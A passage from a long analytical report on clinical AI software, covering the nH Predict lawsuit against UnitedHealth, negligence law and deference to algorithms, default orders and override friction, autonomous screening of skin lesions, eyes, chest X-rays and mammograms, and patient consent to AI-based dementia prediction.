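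The five-year limit makes that second prediction almost inevitable. Suppose a man of 65 would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 years with one, while a woman of 35 would live 3 years without and 35 with. She would gain 32 years and he would gain 11, but within the first five years he gains 4 and she gains 2, so he ranks higher. There may be good reasons to put him first, since he will die sooner if he has to wait. But a surgeon who thinks the woman's later years should count has no way to include them.

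### Performance targets

A manager can make a forecast binding without any rule about individual patients, by judging staff on how closely their results match it. A lawsuit alleges that this happened with nH Predict, a program that forecasts how long patients will stay in post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation some people need after leaving the hospital. The case concerns payment for care rather than screening.

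The program belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest American health insurer. naviHealth reviews care for members of Medicare Advantage plans, through which older people receive government-funded benefits from private insurers. ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with 6 million patient records to predict the person's needs and discharge date.

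The case takes its name from Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, says that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family disagreed with the decision to stop and paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

The plaintiffs allege in their *Amended Complaint* (2024) that the company set targets to keep stays in skilled nursing facilities within 1 percent of the days nH Predict projected. They also allege that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the projections. They base these claims on an investigation by the medical news site STAT. STAT called the 1 percent an "overall target" in its summary of the investigation, published in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

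The target applies to a case manager's patients overall, which leaves her some room for judgment. If it applied to each patient, someone with a forecast of 20 days could stay only about five hours longer, which would leave her none. A case manager with 100 patients, each with a forecast of 20 days, has a combined forecast of 2,000 days and may exceed it by 20. If she allows one patient an extra month, she has to keep the other 99 at least ten days below their combined forecast or miss her target. The forecast does not decide any single case, but every exception uses up some of the allowance, and another patient may get a shorter stay as a result.

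UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls the program a "care support tool" and gives the company's account of how it is used. naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. Coordinators can approve further care but cannot deny it. If they can't determine that the care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program's forecast to plan for the patient's return home and to help set the date of the next review, though they make the final decision on the schedule.

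Even if all of this is accurate, the forecast could still have been binding in practice. The alleged target would have put pressure on the coordinators, not the doctors. A coordinator who had to stay close to the forecast would have good reason to schedule a review for the day it ran out, and to refer the case instead of approving another week. Even if the medical director never saw the forecast, it would then have influenced which patients were considered for denial, and when. No court has found that this happened.

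A lawsuit against UnitedHealthcare also concerns whether the insurer made coverage decisions the way its documents described. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law displaced most of the plaintiffs' claims, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Two contract claims survived because the plaintiffs allege that the insurance documents promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians" and did not mention AI.

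The next important ruling was the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated March 9. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in all seven disputed categories. UnitedHealth has to hand over documents that analyze or discuss nH Predict, and documents about whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. It also has to produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. It may withhold the source code and the underlying data. The personnel records are probably better evidence on this point than the source code because they, unlike the code, could show whether staff were penalized for departing from the forecast.

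The order left open whether nH Predict is used to decide coverage, as a matter for later in the case. It did cite a Senate investigation that found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the company brought in a new contractor and new software together, so the increase does not show how much was due to the software. An Optum spokesperson told Becker's, for *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, that claims that naviHealth is used to make adverse coverage decisions "are false". (Optum is the part of UnitedHealth that includes naviHealth.)

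The case is still far from trial. UnitedHealth got an extension until April 29 to produce the documents (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). In August 2026, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

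### Fear of liability

A doctor with no protocol or target to meet may still follow the software because she fears being sued if she doesn't. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, examines whether English law justifies that fear.

A patient who sues for negligence must show that the doctor's conduct fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the harm. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical and defensible basis, so a doctor cannot always defend herself by saying that her colleagues would have done the same.

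This makes it possible to argue that doctors have a duty to follow AI. If a program detects early cancers more reliably than doctors do, the custom of relying on a doctor's eye alone becomes harder to defend as the evidence accumulates. Courts applying *Bolitho* have already been willing to scrutinize doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology when there was a small chance of serious harm. If a doctor dismisses a correct warning and the patient's cancer spreads, the patient can argue that following the software would probably have prevented it.

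Berz accepts that a doctor could in principle be liable in this way, but she denies that better average accuracy is enough to create the duty. One of her objections is that a program that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. If a program is right in 90 percent of cases and the average specialist in 87 percent, a specialist who is right in 94 percent would harm her patients by always deferring to it. Software rarely comes with figures that would let a doctor make this comparison. The claimant would have to show that the software was better than the doctor in question for that patient, which is seldom possible.

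Another objection is that the doctor often can't tell how far to trust the result. She may not know whether the training data included patients like hers, or why the program flagged this patient. Berz also worries about fairness, because a program can improve care on average while making it worse for people with rare conditions or from groups underrepresented in the data. A general duty to follow the program would require doctors to accept worse care for these patients.

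Deference could also eliminate useful disagreement between doctors and software. In a study that Berz cites, covering more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85 percent of the doctors. But groups that combined humans and AI did better than either alone, because humans and AI made different mistakes. If the law pushed every doctor to adopt the software's answer, it would remove the doctors' mistakes along with their corrections of the software, and the combined group would be no better than the software alone.

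In Berz's view, a duty to follow an AI recommendation should arise only under certain conditions:

- Use of the device is lawful and suitable for the patient.
- A recognized body has endorsed it, such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the NHS. General professional acceptance could later take the place of this endorsement.
- The doctor can find out, in clinical terms, why the software made the recommendation.

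Even then, a doctor with a clinical reason could depart from it. Berz would accept a doctor not using such a tool at all if it was unavailable, if the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or if the patient had refused. She would not accept "mere unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction" as a reason.

These conditions would protect doctors from having to obey software that nobody has properly checked. But they would still make it safer for doctors to agree with an endorsed tool than to override it. A doctor who follows the tool and turns out to be wrong can usually point to the endorsement, while one who departs from it has to justify her decision. Hart could have done so easily because the dialysis catheter was visible. Mitchell says he can sometimes tell by looking at a patient that something is wrong when neither the laboratory results nor the monitor shows it. Judgments like that are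 much harder to defend in court, even when they are right.

Berz thinks doctors who follow the software could also be negligent if they rely on it outside its intended scope or ignore other evidence that contradicts its result. She adds that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose records under its control, which gives hospitals and manufacturers a reason to document how a tool works. Her article proposes how English judges should reason, but doctors act on what they believe a court might do, and some may defer to software well before any court requires it.

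### When a patient's question counts as accepting risk

Pressure on doctors also reaches their patients. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* (Ji and Wang, 2026) describes how this could happen with software that predicts pregnancy complications from medical records, ultrasound and other data.

In one example, a woman is 22 weeks pregnant when the software raises her estimated risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure, from moderate to high. Her clinic may then schedule weekly visits, home blood pressure readings and another ultrasound. Nobody has told her she must accept them. But if the hospital has built the score into its standard orders, her doctor may feel obliged to follow it for fear of liability, and she may come to see any other course as unsafe.

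Suppose she asks whether a visit every two weeks would be enough. Before the software, her question might have led to a conversation about her blood pressure, her job and the two-hour trip to the clinic. Now the weekly schedule is treated as the safe option. Ji and Wang say that departing from the safe option is interpreted as "accepting risk", which makes questions and preferences harder to voice. The doctor might record her question as "patient declined recommended monitoring".

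Berz's proposal could unintentionally encourage this. If a patient's informed refusal is a good explanation for not using an endorsed tool, a doctor who wants to do something else is safer with a refusal on file. But recording one shifts some responsibility for a bad outcome to the patient, and it turns a question about how often to visit into a choice between complying and refusing.

Ji and Wang's article is a perspective based on a selective reading of the literature, not on observations in a clinic, and they say there is very little direct evidence on how pregnant patients respond to AI risk labels. Most of the research they cite is on older forms of prenatal screening, where a false alarm raises anxiety even after further tests have ruled the problem out. They recommend that clinics tell patients which steps are recommended and which are optional, record what the patient prefers, and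 let clinicians override the software if they give reasons. They also want patients to be able to opt out of the score where clinically feasible.

### Defaults and extra clicks

The software's design can lead clinicians to follow its advice even when they aren't afraid of a lawsuit. If referral is the default, a doctor who is busy or undecided ends up referring the patient.

Courtright and colleagues (2024) tested default orders at 11 American hospitals in *Default Palliative Care Consultation for Hospitalized Older Adults With Serious Illness*. The hospitals switched in random order from usual care to a system that automatically ordered a palliative care consultation for people aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, kidney failure or dementia. Doctors could cancel the order. Palliative care specialists treat symptoms and help seriously ill patients plan their care. Among 24,065 patients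 who stayed at least three days, 44 percent had a consultation under the default system and 17 percent under usual care. The length of their hospital stays, the main outcome, did not change.

In that trial, a list of conditions triggered the referral, not an AI score. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians on Serious Illness Conversations Among Patients With Cancer* (Manz et al., 2020) describes a trial that did use a score, but to trigger a reminder instead of a referral. Software estimated which cancer patients were at high risk of dying within six months. Their clinicians received weekly lists of these patients and, unless they opted out, a text message before the appointment prompting them to discuss the patient's goals and wishes. The rate of these conversations with high-risk patients rose from 3.6 to 15.2 percent.

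Both defaults changed what clinicians did, but neither was binding. More than half of the patients with an automatic order never had the consultation, and most of the high-risk cancer patients did not have the conversation. The figures can't show how many doctors agreed with a referral and how many never got around to cancelling it.

Some systems also require an extra step before a clinician can override a result, such as a second click or a box for the reason. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, used simulated psychologists to test a confirmation step in a program that presents AI estimates of depression and post-traumatic stress. They report that the step raised acceptance of the AI's suggestions by 23 percent. The researchers expanded 276 recorded interviews into 480,000 simulated decisions and wrote the rules by which the artificial psychologists accepted or overrode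 a result. One rule changes an override into an acceptance if the override's probability falls below a set level, which represents the effort of overriding. More effort therefore had to produce more agreement, so the experiment provides little evidence of what real psychologists would do.

Cenacchi and colleagues cite evidence that doctors write fewer inappropriate prescriptions when they have to justify exceptions, but that staff often find unsafe ways around complete blocks. Asking for a reason might also reduce careless overrides of screening results, but it would discourage careful ones too unless writing the reason takes very little time.

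A radiologist might have an hour to read 40 mammograms, or 90 seconds for each. Suppose the software flags six of them and she disagrees with four of the flags. Accepting a flag takes one click, but overriding it requires a form that takes three minutes. Overriding all four would take 12 minutes, leaving her 72 seconds for each image. She is formally free to disagree with every result, but each override reduces the time she has to read the other scans.

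## Screening in which no clinician reads the result

When software works alone, its result takes effect before any clinician has seen the image, so no clinician can disagree with it, whereas a radiologist can look at a flagged image and disagree with the flag. In the four uses covered here, the software acts alone only when it clears someone, and it passes everyone else to a clinician. Some of these people are not being screened in the strict sense, because they went to a doctor with a suspicious mole or a cough, but the software sorts them in the same way.

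### From photograph to discharge

DERM, made by the company Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions for the NHS. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) describes the route a patient takes:

1. A family doctor refers an adult with a spot that might be cancer. Staff check that DERM can assess it. Lesions under hair or on mucous membranes, nails, palms or soles are unsuitable, and about a quarter of all lesions are ineligible.
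2. Trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a special magnifying lens, then upload the picture. They need to catch a blurred image here, because the software's accuracy depends on a good one.
3. The software gives the lesion one of seven labels, from melanoma to benign. A lesion with features of two types gets the more serious label.
4. If the label is a cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case online and decides what to do. If it is benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway and receives the result with "safety-netting" advice, which explains when to seek help again.

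Other programs produce a risk score in the third step and compare it with a threshold.

### Gatekeeper or second opinion

DERM's result determines who reaches a clinician. AI can also give a second opinion after clinicians have read the images. In the GEMINI study of breast screening, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled any disagreement. If they decided not to recall a woman but the software flagged her, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram. Used this way, the software could lead to additional recalls but could not clear a woman the first readers had decided to recall.

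Suppose 100 people have a disease, the software detects 90 percent of cases, a specialist detects 80 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The specialist alone finds 80 people. If the software is used as a gatekeeper, the specialist sees only the 90 people it flags and finds 72 of them. If it is used as a second opinion, the specialist finds 80 people and the software flags 18 of the 20 the specialist missed, for a total of 98 if the specialist accepts every correction.

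Dai and Singh (2024), in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, show with a mathematical model that a gatekeeper need not increase missed diagnoses. Their model includes anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one hears. If knowing that the software flagged a patient leads the specialist in the example to detect 90 percent of the cases he sees, he finds 81 people, one more than he would find alone. Anchoring can also lead him to confirm false alarms. Dai and Singh conclude that a gatekeeper generally suits low-risk patients, that a second opinion suits high-risk ones, and that some patients in between are better served without AI. A second opinion saves no specialist time, since the specialist still sees everyone.

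### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause vision loss. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the eye for this damage. The FDA authorized it in 2018, after a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. The software flagged about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 90 percent of the others. Under the agency's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that analyzes medical images is still regulated as a medical device, and this includes LumineticsCore.

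According to Dai and Singh, patients whom IDx-DR clears are not referred to an eye specialist. At the trial's error rate, these patients would include 13 of every 100 people with the disease. The next chance to detect their disease is the following year's examination, if they have one. Dai and Singh report that fewer than 15 percent of people with diabetes get the recommended annual screening, mainly because of its cost and the difficulty of seeing one of the few specialists.

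The same figure is the best argument for the software, because most of the people it examines might otherwise have had no examination that year. If the software misses disease in one of these patients, her eyes are no worse off than if she had stayed at home, but she now believes they are healthy and may be less likely to come back.

### Suspected skin cancer

DERM has a class III CE mark, so it can be sold in Europe as a medical device in the highest risk class. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes DERM as authorized to make clinical decisions on skin cancer "without oversight". NICE took a more cautious position in May 2025, recommending DERM for three years on condition that the company collects more evidence. NICE also wants the software's accuracy monitored regularly and requires a health professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin.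 It left these recommendations unchanged when it last reviewed the guidance in March 2026.

The company's own data from NHS services gave a sensitivity of 97 percent for all skin cancers and 95 percent for melanoma. The data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had a usable final outcome and had gone through a recent version of the software. Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists:

| | DERM | Dermatologists |
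|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity, against dermatologists viewing photographs** | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| **Specificity, against dermatologists viewing photographs** | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| **Sensitivity, against dermatologists seeing patients** | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| **Specificity, against dermatologists seeing patients** | 45.0% | 77.4% |

The differences in sensitivity are small enough that they could be due to chance. But neither study tested whether DERM and the dermatologists were equivalent, so NICE could say only that it had no evidence that DERM misses more cancers. In the comparison with dermatologists who saw their patients, a single dermatologist's diagnosis was treated as correct for every lesion that wasn't biopsied.

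About 6 percent of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, or 60 in every 1,000 patients. With a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 73 percent, the software clears 689 of the 1,000, including 3 who have cancer. About 1 in 230 cleared patients is therefore cleared wrongly. Dermatologists looking at the same photographs would also miss some of the 60 cancers, so not all of these errors result from automation.

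The three patients receive a benign result and the advice on when to return. Some may join a routine waiting list for another skin problem, and a dermatologist could eventually notice the cancer. NICE's clinical experts noted that an in-person appointment also lets a doctor examine the whole body and find lesions that nobody photographed, although dermatology departments are currently too busy to do this.

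There is hardly any evidence for people with darker skin. In one of the two studies, none of the participants had black skin, and in the other, 1 percent did. The company has since reported that DERM missed no cancers in people with brown or black skin, but NICE considered the data too limited to rely on. For example, a program that misses a quarter of such cancers in the long run still has about a 6 percent chance of catching every one in a test on only ten cancers.

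### Normal chest X-rays

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, say that British law currently prohibits software from reporting chest X-rays by itself, because the regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report. In Europe, the company Oxipit has a class IIb CE mark for software that reports X-rays by itself when they show no abnormality. DERM uses ordinary photographs, which involve no radiation. The NHS can therefore let software clear a suspicious mole but not a chest X-ray, regardless of which program is more accurate.

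*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found a pooled sensitivity of 97.8 percent. Four of the studies show how little we can infer from that average about a cleared patient. The last column is calculated from the counts in the review.

| Who had the X-ray | X-rays | Abnormal | Abnormal but cleared | Sensitivity | Errors among the cleared |
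|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 19,632 | 749 | 96.2% | 1 in 1,250 |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 3,033 | 1,011 | 66.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| General population, Russia | 575,549 | 260,348 | 290 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,090 |
| Hospital patients, Denmark | 1,529 | 1,100 | 10 | 99.1% | 1 in 13 |

The software in the Indian study missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, while the software in the Emirati study missed 4 percent. Wrong all-clears were still about equally rare, because so few people in either group had anything wrong. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that 99.9 percent of the people its program clears are healthy, even if the program misses one sick person in three. The software in the Danish study missed less than 1 percent of abnormal X-rays, but 1 in 13 of the people it cleared had something wrong, because most of the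 patients had an abnormality and it cleared only 130 people.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, relying partly on the Russian study, which they conducted themselves and rated as having a low risk of bias. That study reports no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays. It also counts 45 percent of its X-rays as abnormal, although the review puts the usual share at 1 to 20 percent. Both figures would make sense if the study treated as abnormal every X-ray that the software passed on, but then the specificity would be 100 percent by definition and would not measure the software's accuracy. Only two of the 11 studies tested the software on X-rays as they came in, and the Russian one was the larger.

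In a hospital, a wrongly cleared patient still has the doctor who ordered the X-ray. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who read the request might say so in the report, whereas software that receives only the image would report it as normal. Nash and colleagues propose that the doctor could ask a radiologist to look at any X-ray the software had cleared, but a visa applicant who feels well may have no doctor to make that request.

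### Mammography

The case for letting software clear mammograms by itself is that radiologists spend nearly all their reading time on normal images. More than 99 percent of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. However, the best evidence for AI in breast screening comes from trials in which radiologists still read every mammogram.

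The largest trial is MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI support, one radiologist read the mammograms that the software scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years of the last round.

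There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20 percent or more. The result met that standard but did not show that AI support reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

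At least one radiologist read every woman's images in MASAI, so the trial cannot show what would have happened without one. Radiologists may have caught cancers in mammograms that the software had scored as low-risk.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to answering this. Pesapane, Nicosia and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* that it compared several ways of reading the same 55,000 women's mammograms. One radiologist with AI found 261 cancers, and two radiologists without it found 250. AI alone found 98 percent as many as the two radiologists, but this figure is a calculation of what AI would have found. Two radiologists read all the mammograms, and AI alone did not clear any woman.

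A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested a proposal to remove the radiologist from low-risk cases. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, by Allegretto, describes the results, which were published in March 2026. The team screened 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024 and compared ordinary double reading with a strategy that treated a mammogram as normal if the software scored it as low risk. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent, found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, and recalled 5.5 percent of women instead of 4.8 percent. Here too, radiologists also read the mammograms that the software cleared, a protection that women would lose if a program adopted the strategy.

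The net increase in detected cancers is about 31 women. AI support could have helped radiologists find 40 extra cancers among the mammograms they read while the software wrongly cleared 9 women whose cancers ordinary reading would have found, or the numbers could have been 31 and zero. To judge whether it is safe to stop reading low-risk mammograms, a screening program needs the number of cancers in that group, including those that appear in the following two years. The results Allegretto reports are for cancers found at screening.

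The threshold for clearing mammograms may also reflect how much work it saves. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to combine AI with radiologists, lists a simulation in which the researchers chose in advance a cutoff that would exclude about half of all examinations. How much work a cutoff saves is a separate question from how low a woman's risk should be before nobody looks at her images.

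European guidelines still call for two readings of each mammogram. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, argues that current rules allow AI to replace at most one of the two radiologists, partly because it interprets the EU's AI Act as requiring humans to oversee AI decisions in health care. It adds that the meaning of "oversee" is still open and might one day permit AI to read low-risk mammograms alone. In Britain, the radiation rules that stop software from signing off chest X-rays also apply to mammograms. The Norwegian study also found that halving the work of reading screening mammograms would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because each mammogram takes 30 to 60 seconds to read and radiologists have many other duties.

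### After a wrong all-clear

If the software wrongly flags a healthy woman, she has more images and perhaps a biopsy. These are unpleasant, but they will probably show within weeks that she does not have cancer. If the software clears a woman who has cancer, she receives the same letter as hundreds of healthy women, and neither she nor her doctor can tell from it that her case is different. Nobody orders another test, because the result was meant to make one unnecessary.

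A patient who receives an all-clear letter may be free to call the clinic and ask a radiologist to look at her scan, but she would need a reason to doubt the letter before she thought to ask. Until she has symptoms, the all-clear determines what happens to her as firmly as a rule would.

Screening programs have three main ways to limit the harm from missed cases. The first is to screen again. A slow-growing cancer that the software misses this year may be easier to see in two years, when it is larger but still treatable. Repeat screening does little for someone who has a fast-growing cancer or doesn't return. It also works less well if the software keeps making the same mistake. Software that misses 10 percent of cases at random misses only 1 percent twice in a row, but if it can't recognize a certain type of tumor, it may miss that type at every screening until the tumor causes symptoms.

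Another protection is an audit, in which radiologists read a random sample of the images that the software has cleared. Nash and colleagues recommend this for chest X-rays because the usual checks compare radiologists' reports with one another, and the cleared images would have no such reports. An audit mainly measures the error rate. If the software cleared 100,000 people and 100 of them were ill, reading 1 percent of the images would give radiologists a chance to help about one of the 100.

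The sample also has to be large for the measurement to be useful. If 1 in 1,000 cleared images is wrong, radiologists who read 3,000 of them should expect three errors, but they have a 5 percent chance of finding none. If the error rate then doubled, they should expect six, a number that could easily occur by chance at the old rate. With 20,000 images, the expected number would rise from 20 to 40, which would be hard to overlook. But reading 20,000 images takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

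An audit also can't find what isn't visible in the image. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked back at the screening images of 46 women who later had an interval cancer. They classified 8 of the cancers as missed and saw significant but minimal signs of another 10. In 19 cases they judged the original all-clear correct, so another reader would probably not have helped those women.

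The third protection is advice to come back if symptoms appear or persist. This can work for a mole, because the patient can see it change. A woman who finds a lump after a clear mammogram can also follow this advice, provided the earlier result doesn't reassure her so much that she waits. The advice is of little use for diabetic eye disease, which can do lasting damage before the patient notices any vision loss. For any disease, it cannot lead to detection before symptoms appear, which is the purpose of screening.

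### Software that informs and software that decides

The FDA guidance of January 2026 explains when decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. It must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines.
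- It supports a health professional or gives one recommendations.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA interprets the third criterion to mean that software may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision but must not be intended to replace or direct the professional's judgment. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendations. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device.

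All four uses in this section involve images, so the FDA treats the software as a device whether it informs a decision or makes one. A program that marks a spot for a radiologist fails the first criterion, as does a program that sends the patient home.

The distinction matters more for predictions based on medical records. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against, for example, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, for a professional to consider. It would enforce them if the program predicted an event within the next 24 hours. A program that predicts dementia from ordinary records might also escape regulation, but one that also analyzed a brain scan would not.

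The criteria concern what the software is intended to do, not how a hospital uses it. The FDA could therefore treat a risk score as advice even if a hospital makes it binding by ordering staff to follow it.

### What professionals and patients think

For *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues (2026) held group discussions with 16 radiologists and trainees in 2024. All agreed that AI cannot replace human intelligence and can only help people who guide and supervise it. The researchers also spoke to 17 women of screening age and concluded that women might support AI if it noticeably improved health care. Eye specialists seem to share the radiologists' view. Dai and Singh cite a survey of 252 Australian eye care professionals, who strongly preferred to use AI after seeing the patient rather than let it make the first diagnosis.

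Nash and colleagues mention a survey in which 80 percent of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5 percent supported autonomous AI. They attribute the survey to Britain's Royal College of Radiologists but cite an article on patients' views in an American journal, so it isn't clear who the respondents were.

NICE describes interviews with 21 people who were offered an assessment with the AI software DERM. They were very satisfied with the service, especially its speed, although some accepted AI only because a health professional would check the result. The 18 professionals interviewed for the same evaluation also found this check reassuring, but they would accept its eventual removal if the data supported it.

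The lay members of NICE's committee wanted a doctor to see suspicious lesions in person. They worried that people cleared by AI alone might not trust the decision and would go back to their family doctor. If so, doctors could find some of the cancers DERM misses, but there would also be many extra appointments for people who are well.

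## Acting on a predicted disease without the patient's consent

A program that predicts disease needs a person's agreement to four things: the test, the use of AI to analyze it, hearing the result, and any action taken in response. A person can reasonably agree to some of these and not others. One may want a brain scan but not want to hear about a disease he can't prevent. Another may want to know his risk so that he can retire early, but not want doctors to intervene.

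### How one signature comes to cover four decisions

A regional program invites Hanna, an invented 67-year-old patient, for an MRI scan that can show small strokes she may have had without noticing. She reads the leaflet and signs a consent form for the test at the hospital.

The hospital also runs the images through software that predicts Alzheimer's disease. The form mentions "digital analysis of your images", which the screening program counts as consent to AI, though Hanna thought it meant the scanner's own computer. Two weeks later she reads in a message in her online patient record that she has a high risk of developing Alzheimer's within ten years. Nobody asked whether she wanted to know, and it is too late to ask now. The message also gives the date of a memory clinic appointment and the name of a care adviser, who already has her details.

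Hanna can cancel the appointment, so it is a default and not a binding result. Even if she cancels, the prediction stays in her record and the adviser knows about it. Everyone involved could honestly believe that someone else had asked for her consent.

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (the Oviedo Convention, 1997) requires free and informed consent before any intervention in the health field, given after the person has received appropriate information about its purpose, nature, consequences and risks. Hanna agreed to a scan that would look for strokes. Predicting dementia is a different purpose with different consequences, so her signature is poor evidence that she agreed to it. Under a separate rule, people may find out what others have recorded about their health or choose not to. The convention also lets patients withdraw consent at any time, so Hanna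 could have agreed to everything before the scan and still refused the memory clinic.

One conversation before the scan, rather than four separate forms, could have covered all four decisions, as long as Hanna could say yes to some and no to others. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, do not think every background algorithm requires its own signature. They think clinicians should tell patients more about software that matters more to their care.

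If software works from records that a hospital already holds, patients may not have consented even to being screened. There is no test to agree to, and they may not learn that a program has assessed them until someone calls.

### The ordinary rule

The Netherlands signed the Oviedo Convention but has not ratified it, and the United Kingdom has not signed it, so patients in both countries rely mainly on national law. Article 450 of the Dutch law on medical treatment contracts, as reproduced in EDS Fonds' *wgbo tekst wet op de geneeskundige behandelingsovereenkomst* (2019), also requires the patient's consent for procedures under such a contract.

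English judges developed the rule case by case. *Re C*, from 1993, concerned a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who was a patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. He had gangrene in his foot and refused an amputation, although a surgeon put his chance of survival without one at 15 percent. Less drastic treatment averted the immediate danger, but the hospital would not promise not to amputate in future. The judge found that he understood the information, believed it and could weigh it, despite his illness and his delusion that he had been a great doctor. The court prohibited an amputation without his written consent.

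The surgeon gave the man an 85 percent chance of dying from a disease he already had. That forecast was far more alarming than any a dementia model produces, but the man still had the right to refuse treatment. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which now governs such cases in England and Wales, presumes that adults can decide for themselves and doesn't treat an unwise decision as proof that they can't. A program therefore can't conclude that people are already losing their judgment just because they turn down help with predicted Alzheimer's.

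### Whether a prediction can meet the exceptions

The Oviedo Convention allows doctors to treat a patient without consent when an emergency prevents them from obtaining it, but only as far as is medically necessary. This would cover an unconscious man with a head injury. It would not cover someone who may fall ill in ten years, because there is plenty of time to ask. Even a prediction for the next 24 hours would not be enough if the patient was awake and able to answer.

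When a person lacks the capacity to consent, a representative or an authority can give permission, and the person should take part as far as possible. The English test of capacity is whether a person can make a particular decision when it has to be made. A prediction that Hanna will lose this ability in 2036 therefore does not justify bypassing her now. If anything, it is a reason to consult her sooner, because the convention requires doctors to take account of wishes that patients expressed while they still could.

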